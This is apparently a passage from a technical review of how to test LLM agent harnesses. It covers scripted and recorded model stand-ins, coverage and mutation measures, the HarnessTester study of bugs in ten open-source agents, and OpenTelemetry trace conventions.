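The assertions check that the agent retrieved the vehicle's status, listed the available appointments and booked the one with the identifier "IX94", giving "install winter tires" as the reason. The check on the reason looks fragile. Unless the tool accepts only certain reasons, a real model could just as well write "winter tire installation", and the test would fail. The printed test also allows only two real responses, although listing the appointments, booking one and confirming it would normally take three model calls. The printed version may be shortened.

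Switching to the real model partway through is a clever way to test one decision in a long conversation, but the result can again vary from run to run. If a pipeline runs 20 such tests once each, and the agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, all 20 will pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the pipeline would block nearly two out of three releases even when nothing is wrong. Tests that end with a real model need repeated runs and a pass-rate threshold, like any other live evaluation.

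Kohl and colleagues also print the agent's coverage report, which gives 96% overall coverage across three files. That figure combines statements and branches. The tests executed 135 of 136 statements but only 14 of 20 branches, or 149 of 156 in total. Branch coverage alone was 70%, which is more informative because branches determine what a program does when something unusual happens.

The report also covers less code than it may seem to. `agent.py` has 57 statements, which suggests that the agent loop is in the toolkit's library and wasn't counted. The paper doesn't give the coverage before the method was adopted, or how much of the reported coverage came from scripted tests.

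### The cloud-incident agent

BMW's second agent helps engineers find out why a cloud service has failed. An engineer describes the problem, and the agent proposes possible causes based on architecture diagrams, logs and metrics. HKU SPACE's *Innovating at speed* (2025), a reprint of an AWS blog post, reports that a fully automated version found the right cause in 85% of incidents. Kohl and colleagues describe four tests of this agent but don't print the code.

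The first checks the order of the tool calls. The agent should look at the architecture before it reads any logs. Many AWS services produce similar error messages, such as `accessDenied`, so an agent that doesn't know which services are involved may form the wrong hypothesis. Order checks often reject valid runs, as Mohammadi's experiment showed, but here the developers have a specific reason to require the order. Even so, an agent that read the logs first and found the right cause would fail the check.

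The second test uses a real model and scripted tool responses, the reverse of the Munich test. To find out whether the agent recognises a faulty firewall rule, the developers have the tools return the data that an AWS account with that fault would produce, rather than setting up such an account. They then check whether the agent identifies the cause. This measures the model's reasoning about a known situation.

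In the third test, a fault spreads from one service to others, and the agent has to trace the errors in the logs back to their source. In the fourth, the developers update the architecture documents and check that the agent still works. They can then repeat only the tests that involve the changed systems.

### Testing in several languages

Evaluating the agent's replies in German or Chinese requires a grader that can judge whether they are correct. Kohl and colleagues avoid this by checking the agent's actions instead. The agent should call the same tool with the same city whether the user writes "show me events in Munich" or "Zeige mir Veranstaltungen in München". For the phone-number test, developers can translate the customer's message and keep the same assertions.

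These tests require the real model, because a scripted one would return the same response whatever the language of the request. They can also fail over a trivial difference, such as the model sending "München" as the city when given the German request. The event search may well accept "München", but an exact comparison with "Munich" would fail. An agent that books the right appointment but answers a German customer in English will still pass, so the method reduces the need to grade replies but doesn't remove it.

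### The evidence for the method

The abstract says the methods reduce testing costs and improve quality, but the paper contains no measurements of either. Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is qualitative and that better evidence would require a large study comparing development with and without structural tests. Their findings are developers' observations that traces made failures easier to diagnose and that the tests were quick to write and run. The paper doesn't report how many faults the tests found, how long diagnosis took, or how often the tests failed by mistake.

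Research on ordinary software can't fill the gap. The paper cites studies in which automated testing saved money, but also conflicting results on test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code. Some studies found better quality, and others found little benefit or even lower productivity.

The paper's examples also don't quite match its argument. Its case for the method depends on reproducible tests with a scripted model, but the phone-number test uses the real model throughout, the tyre test uses it at the end, and at least the cloud-incident agent's diagnosis tests need it too. By the definitions used so far, these are mostly step-level checks of live runs, with some conditions fixed in advance. Such checks are useful, but they are closer to what the surveyed products already offered than the paper suggests. The clearest examples of fully scripted tests are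 in the toolkit's documentation.

### The Generative AI Toolkit now

Kohl's team introduced the toolkit in an earlier paper, *Generative AI Toolkit* (2024). They described work on agents as "manual, slow, and based on trial-and-error", and built the toolkit to automate it. The toolkit is a Python library with an Apache 2 licence that works with any model available through the Converse API. According to AWS Labs, developers can also use its testing and evaluation features on agents built with other libraries, such as Strands, and connect it to Amazon's AgentCore service. Its traces include the work of subagents, the agents a main agent delegates tasks to, and tests can examine each subagent separately.

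The toolkit does well on three of the four questions for a testing tool. It can replace the model and assert on the recorded steps without an LLM judge. Its tools are usually ordinary Python functions, so testing one component alone is easy. The fourth question is coverage, which the toolkit doesn't appear to measure itself, and the coverage report for the driver-assistance agent has the format of coverage.py, a general-purpose package.

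Its main restriction is that it is tied to Bedrock. A team that calls another provider's interface has to rewrite the classes for the real and scripted models and adapt the trace attribute names. Kohl and colleagues consider this "fairly straightforward", but they haven't reported doing it. The terminology can also be confusing, because the toolkit's documentation uses "trace" for a single recorded operation, which the paper and OpenTelemetry call a span.

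### Kinds of stand-in

A fixed list is only one way to control what happens in a test. The alternatives differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

| Stand-in | Held fixed | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of responses | Every model response, in order | Errors in parsing and retries, lost state, loops that don't stop | Whether the real model would respond that way |
| Function that computes a response | The rule that turns a request into a response | The same, plus whether tool results reach the model | Whether the real model follows the rule |
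| Recorded session | The model's responses in one real run | Whether new code still handles that run | How a new prompt or model would behave |
| Mocked tools with a real model | The tools' results | How the real model handles a rare situation | Faults in the tools themselves |

A fixed list is the simplest to write and read. To test the agent's limit on loops, a developer can script more tool requests than the limit allows and check that the agent stops. AWS Labs also shows how to make a test fail if the agent finishes with prepared responses left over, which catches an agent that stops too early. The documented examples give the tool's arguments as a Python dictionary, which can contain a misspelled argument name but not broken JSON. To test the parsing of broken JSON, a developer needs a stand-in closer to the network.

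The stand-in's position also determines whether a test can run the client library's code for retrying failed requests. That code can still run if the stand-in intercepts the network traffic, but not if the stand-in replaces the provider's whole client library.

Tests with scripted responses are easy to overinterpret. In *AI Agents in Production*, aienhancedengineer describes a test in which a search tool times out and the agent "recognizes the failure" and turns to a fallback tool, but that recognition is part of the script. The test shows that the harness keeps running after the timeout and can run the fallback tool, but a real model might keep calling the broken one.

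When a function supplies the model's responses, they can depend on what the harness sent. The function in the toolkit's example reads the latest message. If the user asks about the weather, it requests the weather tool, and if the message contains a tool result, it repeats the result as the final answer. If the harness lost the result, the final answer would be wrong or missing, and a simple assertion would catch the error. A test with a fixed list of responses can catch it only by also inspecting the harness's requests to the model, which some stand-ins record, including the one in LangChain's *Unit testing*.

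Functions can also contain mistakes. tianpan.co's *How to Integration-Test AI Agent Workflows in CI* has an example that raises a timeout or rate-limit error when the prompt contains certain trigger words, and otherwise requests the weather tool. As printed, the function never gives a final answer, so an agent without a limit on its loops would run forever. This makes it a good test of the limit, but a developer testing something else would have to find out why the test never ended.

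### Recording a session and replaying it

Writing realistic responses by hand takes effort, and a developer may not think of the awkward ones. The alternative is to record a real run. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a typical implementation. During recording, Docker's software passes each request on to the model provider and saves the request and response in a text file called a cassette. During replay, it looks up each incoming request in the file and returns the saved response, without a network connection. OpenAI generates a new random identifier for every tool call, so the software replaces these identifiers with standard ones before comparing requests.

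Running the agent again with the same settings may not reproduce the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Adding rounded numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the provider is processing at the same time. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

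*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, does not guarantee to reproduce a hosted model's output. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a recording meets the conditions for exact replay, without running anything. Its "mocked" mode reruns the agent with the recorded responses from the model and external tools.

Recordings go out of date. LangChain's *Integration testing* warns that changing a prompt, adding a tool or altering the expected steps will make existing tests fail, and advises developers to delete the affected recordings and make new ones. tianpan.co considers these failures useful because they reveal unintended changes to a prompt. But detecting such changes depends on how strictly the software compares requests. By default, vcrpy, the Python package that LangChain recommends, compares the address and type of a request but not its contents. Unless the developer adds the contents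 to the comparison, an agent with a new prompt will receive the old response, and the test may pass.

When the company switches to a new model, every recording becomes stale in a less visible way. The replay still works, but it reproduces the old model's decisions. The test can still find faults in the harness.

Replaying a recorded run can't show whether a new prompt is better than the old one. When the prompt changes, either the request won't match the recording or the agent will receive a response to the old prompt. Docker's suggestion to record one expensive run and replay it for free against 100 versions of the agent's configuration therefore doesn't work.

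Long conversations are harder still, because each request contains everything that came before. If new code changes one tool's result at step two, every later request differs from the recorded one. The developer can record each model call separately, as tianpan.co recommends, but the test then continues with responses recorded for a different conversation. Recorded tool results have a similar problem. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a list of saved results is not enough if the agent makes different calls, so the test needs a rule for calls that have no saved result.

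### How much to replace

Replacing more of the agent makes a test more predictable and less informative. The worst case is a test that replaces the code it is meant to check. Chawla and Koul (2026) measured this effect in *Chronicle*. Their software records every point where an agent calls the model, runs a tool or chooses its next step. In a replay, the developer chooses which of these points run new code and which return their recorded results.

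Chawla and Koul built six small agents, each of which had done something harmful. One was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but it mistook the amount for a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them for about $190,000. For each agent, they added a guard to the tool, such as a limit on the value of a trade. Each test replayed the model's recorded first response and ran the tool. All six tests failed on the code without the guards and passed on the code with them.

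A comparison test that also returned the tool's recorded result failed on both, because it never ran the tool and so couldn't detect the guard. Chawla and Koul then introduced 192 small faults into the guarded tools, one at a time. Their tests detected 51 and the comparison tests detected none. Of the 141 faults their tests missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and the tests couldn't have caught them because a single recording exercises only one case. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label.

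This doesn't count against Kohl and colleagues' scripted model, although Chawla and Koul present recordings as a replacement for handwritten mocks. The scripted model leaves the tools running, so a developer who copied the harmful trade into its script would get much the same test. The experiment is also small and artificial, with six agents that all used simulated models. In each test, the second model call ran "live", which is free and repeatable in a simulation but wouldn't be with a hosted model.

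*langchain-replay*, an early-stage Python package, does the same by default, replaying the model's recorded decisions but running the tools for real. This is usually the best arrangement for testing a harness, as long as the tools work on a test database or a temporary folder, since replaying a recorded request to delete a file will delete the file.

### The case against mocking the model

Many developers distrust these tests because the model is the part of an agent most likely to surprise them. tianpan.co describes a team whose tests pass for six months while a fault in handling malformed tool results goes unnoticed. The team has replaced the model with a stub that always returns the same sentence and never requests a tool, so the tests never run the code that calls tools, retries them or tracks their results. According to tianpan.co, this is worse than paying for live runs because nobody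 notices the missing coverage.

The example is hypothetical, but the mistake is easy to make. Still, the example is an argument only against poor scripts, and tianpan.co's first recommendation is a stand-in for the model that requests tools. A good script can deliberately trigger the failures in the example, such as an empty tool result or a mishandled rate limit.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, warn more generally that a test with a mock is only reliable if the mock behaves like the real code, and that mocks tend to become inaccurate as the real code changes. For an agent, this could happen when a provider adds a field to its responses or starts sending several tool requests at once. The scripted model would keep using the old format, so every test would still pass. A few live calls each night, checked only for their format, would reveal the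 change.

The problem may grow as AI writes more tests. Hora and Robbes examined over 1.2 million changes to 2,168 software projects in 2025. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They did not measure whether the tests were any worse.

Donheiser's objection, that scripted tests miss changes in the model's behaviour, applies however good the script is. Kohl and colleagues don't dispute it. They keep live tests at the top of their pyramid and warn that an integration test that mocks everything reveals little about the integration. They hold that the levels catch different faults, and the best evidence for this comes from Xiong and colleagues, who generated tests for the harnesses of ten widely used agents, using stand-ins designed to follow each harness's own rules about data and state. All ten projects already had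 tests that mocked the model. The new tests found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared.

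## How much of an agent's code existing tests reach

The ten agents in which Xiong and colleagues found 122 bugs already had between 47 and 2,646 tests each. Those tests could miss a bug either because they never ran the faulty code or because they ran it without checking what it did. Line and branch coverage measure how much of the code the tests run, and the mutation score also measures how much of its behavior they check.

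### Lines, branches and injected faults

This function runs a tool that the model has requested and shortens the result if it is too long for the next prompt:

```python
def dispatch(call):
    tool = TOOLS.get(call.name)
    if tool is None:
        return "unknown tool"
    result = tool(**call.args)
    if len(result) > LIMIT:
        result = result[:LIMIT]
    return result
```

Suppose a developer writes two tests. In one, the scripted model requests a tool that doesn't exist, and in the other it requests a tool that returns a very long result. Together, the tests run all seven lines of the function's body, so line coverage is 100%. But the two `if` statements have four branches, and neither test covers the one where the result is short enough to leave unchanged, so branch coverage is 75%.

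Xiong and colleagues measured the Python agents with coverage.py. According to coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*, the tool's overall percentage combines lines and branches, as in BMW's report. Here, the tests cover all 7 lines and 3 of the 4 branches, so the overall figure is (7 + 3) / (7 + 4), or 91%, which makes the missing branch easy to overlook.

Mutation testing goes further than coverage by making a small change to the code, called a mutant, and rerunning the tests to see whether any fail. If `is None` becomes `is not None`, the test with the nonexistent tool will fail, because the function now tries to run a tool that doesn't exist. If `[:LIMIT]` becomes `[LIMIT:]`, the function drops the beginning of the result and keeps the rest. The test with the long result runs this line, but it will fail only if it checks the returned text. If it only asserts that the tool ran, the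 mutant survives, and coverage is unchanged.

Stryker, a mutation tool that Xiong and colleagues used for TypeScript, counts a mutant as undetected if the tests run it and still pass, or if no test reaches it (*Mutant states and metrics*). It counts a mutant as detected if it makes the tests time out. This is sensible for agents, because a mutant that disables the limit on loops may keep a test running forever.

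A mutation score of 100% is often impossible, because no test can detect a mutant that behaves the same as the original code. In the example, changing `>` to `>=` means the code also cuts results of exactly the permitted length down to that length, which leaves them unchanged.

All these measures need the source code, unlike Bhardwaj's coverage of tools and paths.

### Tracing the model's output through a program

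An agent's code also includes a lot that has little to do with the model, such as settings and installation checks. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured LLM-dependent harness code separately. For an agent program *A*, they define it as

LDH(*A*) = { *h* ∈ *H*(*A*) : *s* →d *h* for some *s* ∈ *S* }

where *H*(*A*) is the set of statements in the harness, *S* is the set of statements that call a model, and *s* →d *h* means that *h* depends on *s*, either directly or through other statements.

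A line of code can depend on the model through data or control. The line `result = tool(**call.args)` has a data dependency because it uses arguments that the model wrote. The line `return "unknown tool"` contains nothing from the model, but it has a control dependency because it runs only when the model has named a tool that doesn't exist. Every line in the body of `dispatch` is LLM-dependent.

Agents can have hundreds of thousands of lines, so Xiong and colleagues wrote software to find the dependent ones:

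1. It finds the statements that call a model. Agents do this through many different libraries, and the software has to recognise each of them. It may also have to work out that a variable named `client` holds a connection to OpenAI.
2. It marks the value that each call returns.
3. It follows the marked values through assignments, fields, lists, function arguments and return values, and marks the statements that use them or run because of them.
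4. It repeats this until a pass through the program marks nothing new.

General program analysis tools can do most of the third and fourth steps, but they don't identify which calls return a model's output or account for how agents store that output in messages and tool requests. The software follows only explicit dependencies. If an agent saved the model's text to a file and read it back later, the software would probably stop tracing the text at the file.

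On average, LLM-dependent code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches in the ten agents. Its share of branches was larger than its share of lines in every agent, as one would expect of code that has to check the model's output and decide how to handle it.

### Bugs that wait for a particular response

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in 255 of 3,037 bug reports, or 8.4%, the bug appeared only when the model returned a particular kind of response. The reports came from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. The study included only reports that had plenty of discussion and where reproducing the bug involved a model call.

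Most reported bugs are therefore of other kinds, but the 255 are unusually hard to reproduce because the developer has to get the model to misbehave in the same way again. In one CrewAI bug, the model called `ask_question`, a tool for asking another agent a question, without the required coworker name. The harness filled in `None`, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool tried to treat `None` as text, and the user received the message `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`.

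Unexpected arguments like this caused 62 of the 255 bugs. The symptoms users saw depended on the harness. LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often sent the error back to the model, which kept making much the same mistake in 13 of 29 cases. CrewAI displayed an error message in 5 of 7 cases. Developers have often fixed such bugs by having the harness check the arguments before it runs the tool.

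### Coverage in ten agents

Xiong and colleagues chose open-source agents with at least 10,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), a recent release and tests that would run. The agents write software, review code, operate websites and do research, among other things. The table gives results only for LLM-dependent code.

| Agent | Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
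|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 595 | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 489 | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| SWE-agent | 90 | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| PR-Agent | 478 | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 47 | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
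| RD-Agent | 75 | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

The averages are 44.27% for line coverage, 41.18% for branch coverage and 33.60% for the mutation score. Every agent has equal weight, so GPT Researcher and RD-Agent, which have few tests, lower the averages. Without those two, line coverage would average 53%. The range is more informative than the average. Kimi Code's tests run nearly all of its LLM-dependent code, so high coverage is possible, but RD-Agent's tests run almost none.

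The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage. Browser Use has nearly ten times as many tests as SWE-agent, and more relative to its size, but its coverage is much lower.

In eight of the ten agents Xiong and colleagues studied, line coverage was lower for LLM-dependent code than for the project as a whole. Average branch coverage was slightly higher for LLM-dependent code, at 41% against 37%. The researchers conclude that testers pay too little attention to LLM-dependent code, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, that most of these teams test their whole codebase thinly.

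The 96% coverage of BMW's driver-assistance agent isn't comparable, because it probably leaves out the agent loop.

In mutation testing, about 38% of the injected faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests did run, but every test still passed. The tests therefore detected only a little more than half of the faults they reached.

### Which decisions the tests miss

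Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 conditions, such as `tool is None`, from the LLM-dependent code of all ten agents to find out what kind of code the tests were missing. The tests covered both outcomes of 26% of the conditions and only one outcome of 25%, and never reached the other half.

Two annotators then classified each condition by its purpose in the agent, the kind of check it made and the data it examined. The table gives some of the results. "Fully covered" means the tests tried every outcome of the condition.

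| Classified by | Type of condition | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Handling tool calls | 38% |
| Purpose | Handling feedback, such as tool results | 18% |
| Purpose | Recovering from errors | 18% |
| Purpose | Orchestration (directing the agent's work) | 14% |
| Kind of check | Whether a policy allows something | 50% |
| Kind of check | Value or pattern | 30% |
| Kind of check | Presence or shape of the data | 22% |
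| Kind of check | Size or threshold | 19% |
| Data examined | Contents of a tool call | 43% |
| Data examined | The agent's accumulated context | 22% |
| Data examined | Feedback, such as tool results | 21% |
| Data examined | Text that the model generated | 18% |

Developers test tool calls best, probably because they are the easiest to vary. A tool's definition lists its arguments and their types, so a developer can leave out or misspell each one in turn. Free text has no such list to work from. Orchestration and error recovery often depend on what has already happened in the run, so a test has to recreate several earlier steps to reach the condition. The 50% figure for policy checks comes from only 30 conditions, so the true figure could easily be noticeably higher or lower.

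The existing tests fully covered only nine of the 51 error-recovery conditions in the sample. This is the most worrying figure, because live runs seldom reach that code either.

### Why some mocks reach further than others

All ten projects use mocks extensively, so mocking the model isn't enough to produce good coverage. To find out what produces it, Xiong and colleagues compared the tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of OpenClaw.

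Kimi Code's developers have built reusable parts for their tests. Some construct a model response with all the required fields, such as one that requests a tool or ends the turn. Others play back a series of responses in a valid order. Small local web servers imitate the model provider, so tests can also run the code that sends requests and receives streamed replies. These parts let a developer write a new test by changing only the detail that matters to it.

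OpenClaw's tests also use many mocks, but its developers organised them in a more ad hoc way. One mocked response is enough to test the usual path through a parser, but for each unusual path, a developer has to work out what the response must contain, which callbacks to set up and what state the other components should be in.

The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code and coordinates several agents. Either factor could explain part of the difference.

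These mocks have to follow rules that Xiong and colleagues call agent-harness contracts. In programming, a contract defines what a component must provide and what it can expect in return. An agent's contracts define, for example, which fields a tool request contains, which request each tool result answers, and what must happen before a later step can run.

If a mock breaks a contract, the harness may reject the mocked response before the test reaches the code it was meant for, or the test may fail because of an input that could never occur. One generated test left a required `command` field out of a tool request and expected the harness to fall back on a default that no contract guaranteed. Another passed an internet address in square brackets to a function whose caller always tidies up addresses first. Neither failure revealed a bug, but a developer would have had to investigate both.

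A mock can also accept input that the real provider would reject. In one of the Gemini-CLI bugs that Chen and colleagues describe, a long session stopped with a provider error because the number of tool results didn't match the number of tool calls. Every later prompt produced the same error. A test using a scripted model that accepted any conversation would have passed.

### HarnessTester

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to write tests that respect these contracts. It works as follows:

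1. It finds LLM-dependent code that the existing tests don't run.
2. It asks a model, GPT-5-mini in the experiments, to write a test for that code. The prompt includes general instructions about contracts. They tell the model, for example, to give fake responses the same form as real ones, to build up whatever history the code expects, and to install each mock in the place where the code will look for it.
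3. While writing the test, the model can ask for the definition of a class or function by giving its file and name. If the code needs an `Action` object, the definition shows which fields a fake one must have. Ordinary code looks up the definition, so the model doesn't have to guess.
4. The model refines the test, and HarnessTester moves on to other code that is still uncovered. The instructions favour tests of new behaviour over variations on what the tests already do.

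In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of LLM-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41, which brings the earlier averages to about 70% and 67%. The largest gain in line coverage was 68.77 points, for GPT Researcher. Xiong and colleagues also ran general-purpose test generators on each agent's same files with the same model, and the best of them raised coverage by 13 to 15 points on average.

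The advantage seems to come entirely from the contracts. Without the instructions and the lookup of definitions, HarnessTester gained only about 13 points, no more than its competitors. When Xiong and colleagues removed the two separately for one agent, OpenHands, line coverage gains fell by 43% without the instructions and by 37% without the lookup. This is better evidence for the importance of contracts than the comparison of Kimi Code with OpenClaw, because nothing else about the agents changed.

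For orchestration, which had the lowest coverage of any purpose in the table, the share of conditions that the tests fully covered rose from 14% to 42%.

Mutation scores improved less evenly. SWE-agent's rose by 43 points, but OpenClaw's rose by only 0.39. OpenClaw is so large that the tests written in two hours detected just 185 more of its 46,967 mutants.

### Finding real bugs

Mutants are artificial, so Xiong and colleagues also collected 250 real bugs that developers of the ten agents had fixed in LLM-dependent code. They left out any bug that an existing test could expose. HarnessTester received the location of each bug but not a description or the fix. A test counted as finding the bug if it failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, and a person confirmed that it had failed for the right reason.

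| | HarnessTester | Without contract support | Best general-purpose generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 250 | 43 | 15 | 2 |
| False positives | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total cost | $77.58 | $64.92 | $21.68 |
| Cost per bug found | $1.80 | $4.33 | $10.84 |

HarnessTester did far better than the other two but still missed 207 of the 250 bugs, even with information about where to look. The experiment also makes all three look better than they would in practice, because comparing a test's results on the old and fixed code automatically removes most false alarms. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no fixed code to compare with.

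In a test closer to real use, Xiong and colleagues searched for unknown bugs by running HarnessTester on 100 functions from each codebase, in the latest versions of the agents, and inspected every failure by hand. They found 88 new bugs, but could not report the 11 in Roo Code because its developers had archived the project. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77, and fixed or began fixing 64. One bug received a number in the CVE list, the public register of security flaws.

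Generating the tests cost $81.64, or 93 cents for each new bug. That excludes the time people spent on the failures, which may well have cost more. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) used a similar approach on LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Of the 1,000 distinct failures of generated tests they examined, only 28 came from genuine bugs. To reduce the work for people, they gave the failures to an agent that can read the source code and documentation and run experiments. It reports a bug only if four separate sessions agree. About 91% of its reports were correct, and it caught 72% of the genuine bugs.

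### A secret in the saved history

One of the new bugs HarnessTester found was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites and sometimes has to log in to them. According to Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, the developer can supply a table of secrets, each with a placeholder such as `x_pass`. The model sees only the placeholder, and the harness enters the real password in the form after the model replies.

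The harness can also save a history of the run to a file, and it should replace any secrets with their placeholders first. In simplified form, and with the variables renamed, the function that did this for lists was:

```python
def redact_list(items, secrets):
    return [
        mask(item, secrets) if isinstance(item, str)
        else redact_dict(item, secrets) if isinstance(item, dict)
        else item
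        for item in items
    ]
```

If an item in the list is text, the function masks any secrets in it. If the item is a dictionary (a set of named values), the function passes it to `redact_dict`, which checks each value. The function returns anything else unchanged, including a nested list. An action with the parameter `rows` set to `[["token-123"]]` would therefore leave the token readable in the file.

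HarnessTester's test defined an action with such a parameter and put a made-up token in it. It then placed the action in a valid model output within a valid history, marked the token as secret in the harness, saved the history and read the file. The test asserted first that the token was absent, then that the placeholder was there instead. The first assertion failed. Neither CoverUp, the best general-purpose generator for Python, nor HarnessTester without contract support found the bug. Browser Use's developers fixed it by making the function check nested lists at any depth.

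Scoring live runs would probably never have exposed this bug, because the agent completes its task normally. Coverage wouldn't have exposed it either, because coverage.py counts only jumps between lines as branches, not the choices inside a single expression. A test that saved a list containing one harmless word would have given `redact_list` full line and branch coverage.

### Code that runs and is still wrong

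Long and colleagues provide stronger evidence that running code is not enough to find its bugs. They tried two generators designed to raise coverage, Pynguin and TELPA, on the three frameworks. Their tests ran between 38% and 53% of the lines in the modules they targeted and found no bugs. LogicHunter's tests ran between 62% and 69% and found 40 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 30. The difference in coverage is too small to explain the difference in bugs found. Thirty-two of the 40 bugs raised no error, so only a test that checked for the correct result could catch them. In LlamaIndex, for example, a function for storing facts was supposed to ignore duplicates, but it stored facts as one type of sequence and searched for them as another, so it never found a match and saved every duplicate.

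Of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 108 are also silent. In one, Codex had been editing several files when the harness shortened the conversation to save space. The shortened version left out the edits, and the agent started again with a new plan. A test could have run every line of the shortening code without detecting this, unless the developer had thought to check that the edits were still mentioned.

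Coverage needs careful interpretation when a model has written the tests, as in HarnessTester's case. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for Java methods with known bugs. Coverage was useful for comparing different models' tests when the models worked from the corrected code, but unreliable when they worked from the faulty code and the aim was to expose the fault. A model that reads faulty code can easily mistake the fault for intended behaviour and write a test that requires it. The mutation score doesn't solve this problem, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass and so excludes any test that has exposed the bug. The bugs HarnessTester found are therefore better evidence of its value than its 26-point gain in coverage.

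The ten agents don't show a clear link between coverage and bugs either. HarnessTester found only five bugs in Kimi Code, which had the highest coverage, but seven in GPT Researcher (11% coverage) and 11 in Roo Code (68%). These results are weak evidence, since the agents are few, all popular and open-source, and very different in size. Coverage is much more informative when it is low, because it then reliably shows that nobody has tested a piece of code.

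Neither coverage nor the mutation score measures the quality of the model's choices. An agent's standing instructions are often a long piece of text that one line of code loads. Any test that runs that line covers it completely, even if the instructions are bad.

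## Conventions for traces and for test cases

To test the model's choices, a developer has to find them in the trace, which requires knowing the names the recording software uses. Kohl and colleagues complained that the tools in their survey shared "only basic conventions" for traces and no standard. As of late 2026, the conventions are more developed but still unfinished, and many tools follow them only in part. Test cases are a separate problem, because each tool tends to use its own format for them.

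### One turn as a tree of spans

OpenTelemetry publishes recommended names for spans and their attributes, which it calls semantic conventions. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the phone-number request might produce the trace below. The values are invented, and the tree omits most attributes.

```
invoke_agent service-assistant
│     gen_ai.operation.name = "invoke_agent"
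│     gen_ai.conversation.id = "conv-81"
│
├── chat example-model
│     gen_ai.operation.name = "chat"
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_use"]
│
├── execute_tool get_customer
│     gen_ai.operation.name = "execute_tool"
│     gen_ai.tool.name = "get_customer"
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call-1"
│
├── chat example-model
│     gen_ai.operation.name = "chat"
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_use"]
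│
├── execute_tool update_customer
│     gen_ai.operation.name = "execute_tool"
│     gen_ai.tool.name = "update_customer"
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call-2"
│     gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"id": "C-77", "phone": "555 0142"}
│
└── chat example-model
      gen_ai.operation.name = "chat"
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["end_turn"]
```

Each span's name combines the operation with the agent, model or tool involved. A test should search for spans by attribute rather than by name, because the conventions let frameworks format names differently.

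All five operations have the same parent, so the tree doesn't show which model call requested which tool. AWS's *Evaluate any agent framework with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* explains that the tool call's identifier links the two, because it appears in both the model's request and the tool's span. If the model requested two lookups at once and the harness mixed up the results, the tree would look normal and only the identifiers could reveal the mistake.

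Other agents produce differently shaped trees. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. The foundation's guide to monitoring agents describes the traces of OpenHands, one of the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied. An OpenHands trace has a conversation at the top, then a run, then the agent's steps, with a model call and a tool call under each step. A test that checks only the root's direct children would find every operation in the tree above but no tool calls in an OpenHands trace.

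### OpenTelemetry's conventions in late 2026

The generative-AI conventions have the status "Development", so their names may still change, as they often have. The table follows Greptime (2026) up to version 1.41 and Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) for version 1.42.

| Version | Main changes for agents |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New structure for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
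| 1.38 | An event for evaluation results; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Spans for document retrieval; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Tool spans must include the tool's name; `invoke_workflow`; separate definitions for remote agents and agents in the same process |
| 1.42 | All generative-AI conventions move to a repository of their own |

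Version 1.37 came out in mid-2025 and version 1.42 in June 2026. The move to a new repository lets the conventions' maintainers revise them without waiting for a release of OpenTelemetry's core conventions, but it also left them without a version number. In June, the new repository's front page had only "TODO" under "Schema URL", the address that identifies a version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the repository had still published no release by 21 August. Version 1.41 is therefore the last numbered version that contains the full definitions, and a developer who relies on anything newer has to record the date or the exact commit.

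The conventions cover most of what an agent does, with operations for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, calling a model, running a tool and retrieving documents. Wang also lists planning and memory operations. Planning is a recent addition that was still an open proposal in April 2026. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) argued that planning should have its own span because it has its own duration, errors and place in the tree.

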